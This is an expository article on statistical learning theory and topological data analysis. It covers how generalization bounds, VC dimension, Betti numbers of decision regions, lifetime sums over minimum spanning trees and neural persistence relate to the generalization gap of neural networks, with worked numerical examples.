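# Topological data analysis and generalization bounds for neural networks

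## What a generalization bound is, and what persistent homology measures

A neural network's generalization gap is the difference between its error on new data and its error on its training data. Statistical learning theory tries to find an upper bound on this gap without using the new data. Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points: how many separate pieces it has, whether it contains loops or hollows, and over what range of distances those features last. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to bound or predict the gap from the shape of something that a network produces.

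### Training error, population error and the gap

The usual setting has n training examples, independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A loss function assigns a number to each pair of a weight vector w and an example z. For classification the simplest loss is 1 when the network with weights w gives z the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. The training error of w is its average loss over the n examples, and the population error is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Then

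generalization gap of w = population error of w − training error of w.

Experimenters can't compute the population error exactly because the distribution is unknown, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. A network that labels 99% of its training images correctly and 91% of its test images has a gap of about 8 percentage points. A network can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, one that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time on both training and test data, so its gap is zero.

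A generalization bound is an inequality that caps the gap and holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. The easiest case is a single model that somebody fixed before seeing any data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent variables, gives

probability that the gap exceeds t ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Training breaks the assumption, since it picks the model after looking at the data, and tends to pick one whose training error came out low partly by luck. The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of N models has a gap above t is at most N exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t:

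t = √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N models have a gap of at most t, including the chosen one, however it was chosen. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a thousand candidate models give a bound of about 1.0 percentage point and a million give about 1.3. The bound grows slowly because it depends on N only through ln N. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats ln N as the description length needed to single out one member of the set. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, note that the form √(complexity/n) recurs with other measures of complexity in place of ln N.

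Sometimes the bound is large because the problem cannot be learned from the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, n of them in the sample, and the candidates are all 2^(2n) possible assignments of "even" and "odd". Some candidate fits the sample perfectly, but it can only guess on the students outside the sample, who are at least half of the total, so its population error is at least 1/4. In the formula, ln N = 2n ln 2, and the bound is at least √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 for every n. This is worse than the 0.5 error of a coin toss, so the bound is useless here, as it should be, because the sample contains no information about the other students.

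### Infinite sets of models

Weights are real numbers, so one network architecture stands for infinitely many models and ln N is infinite. Two standard devices replace it.

The covering number of a set at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover it. Take the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. Balls of radius 0.4 cover one point each, so the covering number is 4. At radius 1 it is 3, since one ball holds both 0 and 1; at radius 2 it is 2, and at radius 4 a single ball is enough. For a set of weight vectors the argument runs as follows. Suppose the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two weight vectors. Moving from w to the nearest ball centre then changes the training error by at most Lr and the population error by at most Lr, hence the gap by at most 2Lr. The centres are finite in number, and the union bound applies to them. If N_r is the covering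 number, then with probability at least 1 − δ

worst-case gap ≤ 2Lr + √( (ln N_r + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where the worst-case gap is the largest generalization gap among all the weight vectors in the set. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, sketch this proof as the starting point for the topological bounds. Small balls shrink the first term and raise the second, so a user of the bound has to trade one against the other.

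Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of a set of models can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, look for the model in the set whose losses agree best with the signs, and average over the coin tosses:

Rad = (1/n) · average over signs of [ max over w of Σ σ_i · loss(w, z_i) ].

For losses between 0 and B, the worst-case gap is at most 2 Rad + 3B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), again with probability at least 1 − δ. A set containing one model has Rad = 0, because the signs cancel on average. If the losses are 0 or 1 and every pattern of losses comes from some model in the set, the model that maximizes the sum has loss 1 wherever the sign is plus and 0 elsewhere. The sum is then about n/2, so Rad = 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. For N models with losses up to 1, Rad is at most √(2 ln N / n), which matches the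 finite case up to a constant.

Applied to every weight vector that a large network could have, these bounds are vacuous, meaning so large that every possible error rate satisfies them. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a network with d weights has at most 2^(32d) versions, so ln N is about 22d. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the formula gives a gap of at most 15, but the gap can never exceed 1. Covering numbers do no better, since ln N_r also grows in proportion to d. Rademacher complexity doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues found by experiment in 2017, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts, that the networks people use in practice easily fit random data. A set of models that can match random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, whatever its members do on real labels.

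Shrinking the set does not always help. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed linear classifiers and neural networks with more parameters than the data require, trained them by gradient descent, and kept only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs. All of these had a test error below some small ε, but a bound over that set was still larger than 1 − ε. Leroux and colleagues present the result as covering any fixed set of models in deep learning, which is a stronger claim than the original paper's abstract supports. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), leaves open that such bounds may work when training uses explicit regularization such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

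Topological bounds instead use the training trajectory, the set of weight vectors that an optimizer visits, usually recorded after the training loss has become small. The trajectory of one run covers a tiny part of the weight space, but it depends on the training data. The union bound needs a set fixed in advance, so these theorems include an extra term for the dependence.

### Homology and Betti numbers

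Homology is the part of topology that counts holes. For each dimension k, it assigns a shape a whole number called the Betti number β_k. *Topological Data Analysis* (Wasserman, 2016) describes β_0 as the number of connected components, β_1 as the number of holes that a piece of string can surround, and β_2 as the number of holes, or voids, that only a surface can surround. A circle has β_0 = 1 and β_1 = 1. A hollow sphere has β_0 = 1, β_1 = 0 and β_2 = 1. Its β_1 is 0 because any loop on it can shrink to a point, and its β_2 is 1 because it encloses a void. The surface of a doughnut has β_1 = 2, with one loop around the tube and another around the central hole, and β_2 = 1. Bending or stretching a shape does not change these numbers.

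To compute Betti numbers, one builds the shape from points, edges, filled triangles and solid tetrahedra. A cycle is a collection of edges with no loose ends, and β_1 counts the independent cycles that are not the rim of a collection of filled triangles. Three edges that form an empty triangle give β_1 = 1. Filling in the triangle makes the cycle a rim, so β_1 drops to 0. β_2 is the same count one dimension up, for triangles that enclose an empty space.

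The homology of a finite set of points gives only the number of points, which is β_0, because every other Betti number is 0. The standard approach is to put a ball of radius r around each point and study the union of the balls. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) shows that this union has the same Betti numbers as the Čech complex, which software can store and which joins a group of points whenever their balls have a point in common. Most programs use the Vietoris–Rips complex, which takes less computation. It joins a group whenever every two of its members lie within distance t = 2r of each other, so it needs only the table of pairwise distances.

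The two complexes can have different loops. For three points at distance 1 from each other, edges join each pair at t = 1, but the three balls share no common point until t ≈ 1.15. Between these values, the union of balls has a hole. The Vietoris–Rips complex fills the triangle at t = 1, so it never has the hole. The two complexes contain the same edges at every t, so they always have the same components.

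Chazal and Michel also note that the radius is hard to choose in practice, because small balls stay separate while large ones merge into a blob. Persistent homology avoids the choice by letting the scale t grow from 0 and recording when each component, loop or void appears (its birth) and vanishes (its death). The difference between the two is its lifetime, and the list of all birth–death intervals is the barcode. For example, the four corners of a square with side 1 are four separate components at t = 0. At t = 1 the sides appear, the components merge into one, and a loop is born. At t = √2 the diagonals appear and the square fills in, so the loop has a lifetime of about 0.41.

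### Four points on a line

The record for components is simple, as the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line show. At t = 0 there are four components. The points 0 and 1 join at t = 1, the point 3 joins them at t = 2, and the point 7 joins the rest at t = 4. Every component is born at t = 0, so the merge scales 1, 2 and 4 are also the lifetimes. One component survives forever and is usually left out. No loops or voids form, because the points lie on a line.

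The same numbers are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree on a set of points joins all of them with edges and contains no closed circuit, and a minimum spanning tree has the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm finds one by going through the pairs of points in order of distance and keeping an edge whenever its ends are not yet connected. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7, the distances in order are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The algorithm keeps the edge 0–1 of length 1 and the edge 1–3 of length 2, skips 0–3 because those points are already connected, and completes the tree with the edge 3–7 of length 4.

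The equality holds for any finite set with a distance on it, not only for points on a line. This is because Kruskal's algorithm keeps an edge exactly when it connects two separate components, which is also exactly when a component dies as the scale grows. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) contains a proof along these lines. Some texts measure scale by ball radius, which halves every death time, so the tree edges in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) are twice as long as the bars.

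The lifetime sum, written E_α, is the sum over the edges of a minimum spanning tree of edge length raised to a power α. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, use it as the complexity term in a bound, and point out that one and the same tree is minimal for every α ≥ 0. For the four points:

- E_1 = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7
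- E_0.5 = 1 + √2 + 2 ≈ 4.41
- E_0 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

At α = 0 the sum is the number of edges, which is one fewer than the number of distinct points. At α = 1 it is the total length of the tree. If the two middle points move so that the set is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 7, the edges become 0.1, 0.1 and 6.8. E_1 is still 7, as it is for any points on a line that start at 0 and end at 7. E_0.5 falls to about 3.24, because a power below 1 gives short edges relatively more weight and three points are now very close together. Doubling all the distances doubles E_1, multiplies E_0.5 by √2 and leaves E_0 unchanged. The persistent homology dimension, a fractal dimension that enters several of the trajectory bounds, comes from how these sums grow as one samples more points.

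### A term in a theorem and a predictor of the gap

A complexity measure is a number, computed from a trained network or its training run, that should be larger when the gap is larger. Support for a measure can come from a theorem that includes it in an upper bound, or from experiments in which it rises and falls with the gap. Neither implies the other. A bound that allows an error of 1,500%, for example, is compatible with every ordering of the true gaps, so it gives no reason to expect that the network with the larger bound has the larger gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) judged that almost all bounds of the time were vacuous on the tasks people cared about, and concluded that the proofs could not be treated as evidence of a causal link. They measured correlation instead, and most later work on topological measures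 has used their correlation scores.

Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of trained networks scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average over all pairs. It is 1 when the two rankings coincide, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

A hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, can produce a high τ by itself. Suppose someone trains eight networks using two learning rates (the size of the optimizer's steps) and four batch sizes (the number of examples per step).

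| Learning rate | Quantity | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 | Batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | gap, points | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Small | measure | 22 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Large | gap, points | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Large | measure | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 |

Raising the learning rate lowers both the gap and the measure, so all 16 pairs with different learning rates agree. Of the 12 pairs that share a learning rate, 6 agree and 6 disagree, as expected by chance. The overall τ is fairly high, at (22 − 6)/28 ≈ 0.57, but the measure doesn't help predict the gap once the learning rate is known.

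The granulated Kendall coefficient evaluates each hyperparameter separately. It computes τ among networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, then averages over all settings of the others. The mean of these coefficients across hyperparameters is a single score, Ψ. In the example, the coefficient is 0 for batch size and 1 for learning rate, so Ψ = 0.5. The measure's failure on batch size is less visible in Ψ, which averages over only two hyperparameters here. Jiang and colleagues varied seven, and found that in their experiments a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random would score τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11. Studies of trajectories often vary only learning rate and batch size, as Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli (2023) did in *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions*. In such studies, the two separate coefficients matter more than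 their mean.

Even the perfect coefficient for learning rate proves little, because learning rate may drive the measure and the gap separately. Conditional mutual information addresses this. It uses two facts about each pair of networks, which one has the larger measure and which one has the larger gap. Among pairs that share the value of a chosen hyperparameter, it measures how much information one fact gives about the other, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The example scores about 0.25 with nothing held fixed and 0 with learning rate held fixed. Jiang and colleagues take the smallest value over all choices of at most two hyperparameters to hold fixed, so a measure must stay informative under every choice to score well. The score ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks networks backwards would score 1.

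They applied these scores to 2,187 convolutional networks, which are built for images, with three values for each of the seven hyperparameters. All the networks trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. A measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in a proved bound, scored τ = −0.537 and Ψ = −0.434, so networks with a larger value tended to have a smaller gap. It also had the highest conditional mutual information of the norm-based measures, for the reason just given. A measure of sharpness, the inverse of the largest relative perturbation of the weights that keeps the training error within 10%, scored 0.484 and 0.516. Ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gave 0.714 and 0.487, so scores around 0.5 on a design like this are strong. They are still correlations, and Jiang and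 colleagues called their granulated score only a small step towards causal conclusions.

### Where topology enters

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts the field by the part of the network under study. Any object with a shape could supply a topological complexity measure, but three kinds have mattered for generalization. The first is a classifier's decision region for a label, which is the set of inputs to which it gives that label. Betti numbers count the region's pieces and holes. The second is a graph built from the network's weights and activations (the values that neurons take on a given input). Its points are neurons, and persistent homology can run on it using some notion of closeness between them. The third is the training trajectory, a finite set of points in a space with one dimension per weight. Given a distance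 between weight vectors, its lifetime sum comes from a minimum spanning tree, as it did for 0, 1, 3 and 7.

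## Counting the components and holes of decision regions

A two-class network has infinitely many possible weight vectors but can label n examples in at most 2^n ways. The oldest topological generalization bounds are based on how many of these labelings the network can produce. This number is at most the number of connected pieces into which the examples divide the weight space. Later work counted the connected pieces and holes of the region of input space that a network assigns to a class.

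### Labelings and the VC dimension

The growth function Π(n) of a set of classifiers is the largest number of labelings that the set can produce on n inputs, over all choices of those inputs. The set shatters n inputs if it can produce all 2^n labelings of them. The VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can shatter.

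Suppose a classifier with weights a and b labels a number x positive when ax + b > 0. It shatters the inputs 1 and 2. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3 it can produce only six of the eight labelings, because the label changes at most once along the line, which rules out + − + and − + −. The same holds for any three inputs, so the VC dimension is 2.

Two weight vectors that give the training examples the same labels also make the same errors on them. When the loss only records right or wrong, the number of labelings can therefore stand in for the number of models in the earlier bound on the Rademacher complexity:

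Rad ≤ √(2 ln Π(n) / n).

This holds for infinite sets too. Sauer's lemma gives Π(n) ≤ (en/v)^v once n is at least the VC dimension v, so log Π(n) grows slowly and the generalization bound shrinks as n increases. When n is at most v, some sample of n inputs allows all 2^n labelings, and the generalization bound for that sample exceeds 1. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, recount a 1989 theorem of Blumer and colleagues that extends the point to any learning method. A method that works for every data distribution exists only if v is finite, and the sample it needs grows in proportion to v. In practice, a network's data come from only one distribution, which may be much easier than the worst.

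### Cutting up the weight space

The six labelings in the example can also be counted geometrically, in the plane of all pairs (a, b). The label of x = 1 changes across the line a + b = 0, and the labels of x = 2 and x = 3 change across 2a + b = 0 and 3a + b = 0. These three lines through the origin divide the plane into six sectors. No label changes inside a sector, so there are at most six labelings.

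The same argument works whenever the output, for a fixed input, is a polynomial in the weights. Each example gives one polynomial, and removing the zero sets of these polynomials from the weight space leaves connected pieces. No polynomial can change sign within a piece, because it would have to pass through zero, so there are at most as many labelings as pieces. There can be fewer. For example, w² − 1 is positive for both w > 1 and w < −1, which are separate pieces with the same label.

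Milnor bounded the number of connected components for systems of polynomials in 1964, and Warren proved a more convenient result in 1968. If n polynomials of degree at most d depend on W variables, and n is at least W, then they can take at most

(4edn / W)^W

combinations of plus and minus signs. For the three lines this gives 266 instead of 6. The formula is still useful because n is in the base and not in the exponent, so 2^n eventually overtakes it. With two weights and degree 1 that happens at n = 13, which proves that the VC dimension is at most 12. The true value is 2.

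Goldberg and Jerrum applied Warren's theorem to any classifier whose label depends on the truth or falsity of s polynomial inequalities of degree at most d. Suppose the classifier shatters v inputs. Substituting these inputs leaves sv polynomials in the W weights, and they must take at least 2^v sign combinations. Allowing for zeros doubles the base of Warren's formula, so 2^v ≤ (8edsv/W)^W, or

v ≤ W log₂(8eds) + W log₂(v/W).

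If v/W is below 8eds, the second term is smaller than the first, so v is less than 2W log₂(8eds). Otherwise v is at most 2W log₂(v/W), which is possible only when v ≤ 4W, and 4W is also less than 2W log₂(8eds). So v ≤ 2W log₂(8eds) in both cases.

They then extended the result to computer programs. A program that runs for t steps of arithmetic and comparison can follow at most 2^t paths, and its polynomials have degree at most 2^t, so the logarithm is proportional to t and the VC dimension is at most of order Wt. The most common activation function today, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs max(0, x) and needs only one comparison. A fully connected ReLU network uses each weight once per input, so t is of order W and the VC dimension is at most of order W². Without the restriction to polynomials, even a classifier with a single weight y can have infinite VC dimension, as does the one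 that gives a positive label when sin(xy) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) contains an exponential, so Warren's theorem doesn't cover networks of sigmoid units. In *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre (1997) instead used Khovanskii's bounds on the number of components for systems that mix polynomials and exponentials. They showed that if every system of equations that arises has at most B components, the VC dimension is at most 2 log₂B + (16 + 2 log₂s)W, where W is the number of weights. A system can involve up to W examples, and each example needs its own copy of every unit, so a network with U units gives about WU exponentials. Khovanskii's bound for q exponentials contains the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2), so log₂B is of order (WU)², and so is the bound on the VC dimension. It was the first polynomial bound for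 sigmoid networks.

### The bound for a deep ReLU network

The output of a ReLU network is not a single polynomial in the weights, since every unit switches between two formulas. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, dealt with this by cutting the weight space one layer at a time. The input to a first-layer unit is linear in the weights, so the n examples and k₁ units of that layer give nk₁ linear functions. Their zero sets cut the weight space into pieces, and inside one piece every first-layer unit is either on or off for each example. The inputs to the second layer are then polynomials of degree 2, which cut each piece further. The process goes on to the output, where the degree is at most L, the number of layers. Multiplying the counts gives, for n large enough,

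Π(n) ≤ product over layers i of 2(2e·n·i·k_i / W_i)^(W_i),

where k_i is the number of units in layer i and W_i is the number of weights in layers 1 to i. The exponents add up to at most WL, and the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. Weights near the input appear in more factors, so they raise the bound more.

They also built ReLU networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight. These networks store labels in the binary digits of the weights. The first layer selects one stored number, and the remaining layers read off one of its digits. A deeper network can read more digits from each number.

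In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. With a single output, for a two-class version of the task, this network has W ≈ 5.25 million and L = 4. The explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues then gives a VC dimension of at most about 356 million, roughly 7,000 times the number of images. Bounding the term 2 Rad in the generalization bound with Sauer's lemma then gives a value below 1 only with about 13 billion images. Counting the 32 bits of each weight gives a VC dimension of at most 168 million, so for this network the topological argument gives a looser bound than a count that ignores the shape of the weight space.

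A sharper count would not make the bound useful. Networks of this kind can fit random labels, so Π(n) is probably close to 2^n at this sample size, whatever the exact VC dimension is.

### Betti numbers of a decision region

Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, applied topology to the input space rather than the weight space discussed above. They measured a network's complexity by the sum of the Betti numbers of the region it labels positive, and derived upper and lower bounds on this sum for shallow and deep networks with sigmoid-type activations. According to *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), the sum can be exponentially larger for deep networks than for networks with one hidden layer.

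A one-input ReLU network shows why depth has this effect. The tent function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) uses two units. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output makes two tents, and ten applications in total make 512. The region where the output exceeds ½ then consists of 512 separate intervals, so 20 hidden units give β₀ = 512. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend to the output, so 512 intervals need about a thousand units.

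In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) trained ReLU networks on two-class data in the plane. They sampled 5,000 points per data set from discs and circles, and varied the Betti numbers of the positive class from β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0 up to 30 each. The networks had one to six layers and up to 500 units in the first layer, and they trained each architecture from 100 random starts. For each data set and depth, they found a width below which even the best run failed. For example, three-layer networks with fewer than four first-layer units did not learn data with two components and one hole. A network with one hidden layer of 12 units could learn two discs, but it failed on two discs and two rings from every random start.

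From these runs they conjectured that the largest possible β₀ grows at least as fast as h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer and ℓ is the number of layers. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* proves their conjectured exponential gap in β₀ between shallow and deep networks.

Betti numbers describe each class separately, so they miss how the classes lie relative to each other. Two interlocked rings have the same Betti numbers as two separate rings, but can be much harder to classify. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved that no ReLU network whose layers all have width 3, whatever its depth, can perfectly classify two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. Their proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one curve winds through the other. The last layer separates the classes with a plane, and two curves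 on opposite sides of a plane have linking number 0, so the earlier layers would have to unlink the rings. An invertible linear layer preserves the linking number up to its sign. Applying ReLU can be treated as a gradual motion in which the curves never touch unless they touch at the end, so it also preserves the linking number if the curves remain disjoint. A non-invertible linear layer flattens the space and makes linked curves intersect, after which no layer can separate them.

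Extra width removes the obstacle, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A skip connection can compute |x| = x + 2·max(0, −x), which folds the space. Ren and Lim also estimated how strongly pairs of CIFAR-10 classes are linked, and found that more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for the architectures that cannot fold.

### Why a limit on expression does not bound the gap

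Guss and Salakhutdinov present their work as a study of generalization, and they prove one theorem related to it. If no network of a given architecture has a positive region with the same Betti numbers as the true class, then every such network misclassifies some points. The theorem gives no lower bound on how many. Suppose the true class is a ring whose hole contains 0.1% of the data. A network that can only produce discs covers the hole and is wrong 0.1% of the time. It is wrong about equally often on the training examples, so its generalization gap is about zero. The restriction affects how well the network can fit the data, which is separate from the generalization gap. *On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2015) extends the sum of Betti numbers to several classes and proves an upper bound on it that grows with depth. The paper accordingly uses the sum as a measure of representation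 power when it analyzes the training error.

An upper limit on Betti numbers does not control the gap either. Convex regions in the plane have one component and no holes, but their VC dimension is infinite. If n points on a circle are labeled in any way, the smallest convex region around the positive points leaves out every negative one, so convex regions can shatter sets of any size. Conversely, a region with a million components still has a small gap by Hoeffding's inequality if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. A uniform bound depends on how many different regions the training algorithm can choose between, which is why the theorems of Warren and Khovanskii concern the weight space.

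### Measuring the boundary of a trained network

The Betti numbers of the region that training actually produces might still predict the gap well, even without a theorem linking the two. Testing this requires computing them. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) gives an exact method for ReLU networks and applies it to decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. Its experiments cover 50 networks per architecture, with two to four inputs and one or two hidden layers. All the networks are untrained, with random initial weights, so the results can't show whether Betti numbers predict the gap.

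Sampling the boundary is very difficult for images, which have thousands of inputs. A grid with 100 values per direction has 10,000 points in the plane and 100^3072 points in the input space of CIFAR-10. Burfitt and colleagues point out that distances between random points also become nearly equal in high dimension. Two random points in the 3,072-dimensional unit cube lie about 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Nearly all edges between such points therefore appear at nearly the same scale, so persistent homology has hardly any range of scales in which a loop could last. Real images are less uniform than random points, but the usual remedy is still to reduce the dimension first, which can create or destroy holes. Guss and Salakhutdinov compressed CIFAR-10 to three dimensions and took 1,000 images of cars. The resulting complex had 20.8 million simplices (points, edges,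 triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), and the whole computation took about 13 minutes.

Two approaches from 2019 avoid sampling the boundary of a large network. Burfitt and colleagues report that Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody build a labeled version of the Čech complex for lower-dimensional data. It captures the shape of the space between the classes, where any good boundary must lie. Because the complex comes from the data, it indicates how complicated a boundary the task requires. This helps with choosing a model, but matching a network to that boundary takes a separate step. Chen, Ni, Bai and Wang add a topological penalty to the training loss. A small island of one class appears inside another where the network's output function has a peak above the threshold. The penalty acts on significant critical points such as these peaks and steers training towards a boundary with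 simpler topology.

*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020) tested a measure of the decision boundary as a predictor of the generalization gap, in a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The measure uses the correlation dimension, a type of fractal dimension. To estimate it, Alexiev counted the pairs of examples with different labels that lie within distance r of each other, for a range of r, and took the slope of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. He did this once with the true training labels and once with a network's predicted labels on mixtures of two training images, which fall between the classes. The measure is the absolute difference between 1 and the ratio of the two dimensions.

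In the best setting, the measure's conditional mutual information with test performance was 0.041 on the first of the competition's public tasks and 0.020 on the second. A baseline based on the size of the network's derivatives scored 0.0094 and 0.031, so each method scored higher on one task. Using 150 batches of images instead of 100 did not raise the measure's scores, and Alexiev suspected a large variance. He judged the measure uncompetitive with the best entries. Apart from sampling noise, the dimension from the training labels is the same for every network trained on the same data, so only the estimate from the mixtures can distinguish two networks.

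Burfitt and colleagues measured the area of the decision boundary instead of counting holes. A formula that Weyl published in 1939 implies that the volume of a thin layer around a smooth surface is nearly proportional to the surface's area. To estimate the layer's volume, they drew 100,000 random points and checked how often a tiny change to the input, chosen to raise the loss as fast as possible, changed the predicted class. The random error of the estimate depends on the number of points and not on the dimension, and the probability that it exceeds 0.01 is about two in a billion. However, this search can miss a nearby boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the layer's volume.

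They measured the volume in small cubes around the training images, and also in cubes around boundary points that lie between images of different classes. They varied only the dropout rate, which is the probability of switching off each unit of the last hidden layer during a training step, from 0 to 0.5, with ten random starts for each setting. For convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy:

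| Data and optimizer | Dropout rate with the smallest volume | Dropout rate with the best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | highest usable rate | highest usable rate |
| MNIST, Adam | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST, Adam | about 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.2 to 0.3 | level from 0.3 to 0.5 |

The volume between the classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving, so only one of the two measurements fits the idea that better networks have smaller boundaries. The experiments compared these volumes with test accuracy, not the generalization gap, and varied a single hyperparameter, so dropout may affect both volume and accuracy. Results for fully connected networks on MNIST were less regular. Accuracy peaked near a dropout rate of 0.1, close to where the volume around the training images was smallest, while the volume between the classes fell steadily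 with one optimizer and rose steadily with the other.

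## Topological summaries of weights and activations

The weights and activations of a trained network are much easier to measure than its decision regions, which lie in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their survey, Ballester and colleagues found more topological studies of hidden and output neurons than of any other part of the network. Most of this work is empirical and uses measures that do not appear in any proved bound. Such a measure is worth computing only if it predicts generalization better than a simple quantity such as the norm of the weights (the length of the vector that lists them all).

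### Neural persistence

*Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) defines a measure from the weights alone. It treats each layer as a graph with an edge from every input neuron to every output neuron. An edge's strength is the absolute value of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network, so strengths lie between 0 and 1. At the start, every neuron is a separate component. Edges are then added from strongest to weakest. When an edge of strength s joins two components, one of them dies with a lifetime of 1 − s. The one component that survives to the end is assigned a lifetime of 1.

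For example, take a layer with two inputs, three outputs and these strengths:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The edge of strength 1.0 joins x₁ and y₁, the edge of strength 0.9 adds y₂, and the edge of strength 0.8 adds x₂. The edge of strength 0.7 changes nothing because x₂ and y₂ are already connected, and the edge of strength 0.2 adds y₃. These merges give lifetimes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and the component that remains has lifetime 1. Neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squares of all five lifetimes, √1.69 = 1.3. The largest possible value for a layer with N neurons is √(N − 1), which is 2 here, so the normalized value is 0.65. The value for a network is the average over its layers. The computation is Kruskal's algorithm run from the largest weight to the smallest, so it takes little more time than sorting the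 weights.

Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence for early stopping. The usual method stops training when the loss on a validation set (examples kept out of training) has not improved for a given number of epochs, or passes through the training data. They instead stopped when neural persistence had not risen for that long. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, they trained 100 networks and compared the two methods under 625 combinations of waiting time and the epoch at which monitoring begins. Using neural persistence ended training half an epoch earlier on average and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. It needs no validation set, so those examples can be used for training.

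They also permuted some of the training and validation labels at random. When most labels were wrong, early stopping based on validation loss triggered late or never, and test accuracy was poor. Early stopping based on neural persistence still triggered at about the same time as before. The comparison is somewhat biased toward neural persistence, since loss on wrong validation labels is a poor measure of accuracy on correct ones.

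Results were weaker in other experiments. On CIFAR-10, some configurations made training run up to 15 epochs longer, out of 80. For convolutional layers, stopping on neural persistence lowered accuracy by up to 4 points, and no configuration both shortened training and improved accuracy.

The value of neural persistence does not track accuracy either. Rieck and colleagues started some small networks with a value of about 0.90 and others with about 0.38, and both groups reached similar accuracies. Among the networks from the first group that finished between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from about 10% to 86%. The early-stopping rule therefore relies on when neural persistence levels off. The only simple baseline they tried, a norm of all the weights, never triggered the rule. A norm that keeps growing throughout training would never trigger it, so this failure doesn't show that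 neural persistence contains information about generalization.

### What neural persistence mostly measures

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, traced neural persistence to the variance of the weights, after scaling to between 0 and 1, and to their spatial concentration, meaning how far the large weights gather in a few rows or columns of the weight matrix. Swapping the strengths 0.7 and 0.2 in the example shows the effect of concentration. The large weights then reach all three outputs, the tree uses the edges 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the normalized value falls from 0.65 to 0.53, although the six weights are the same.

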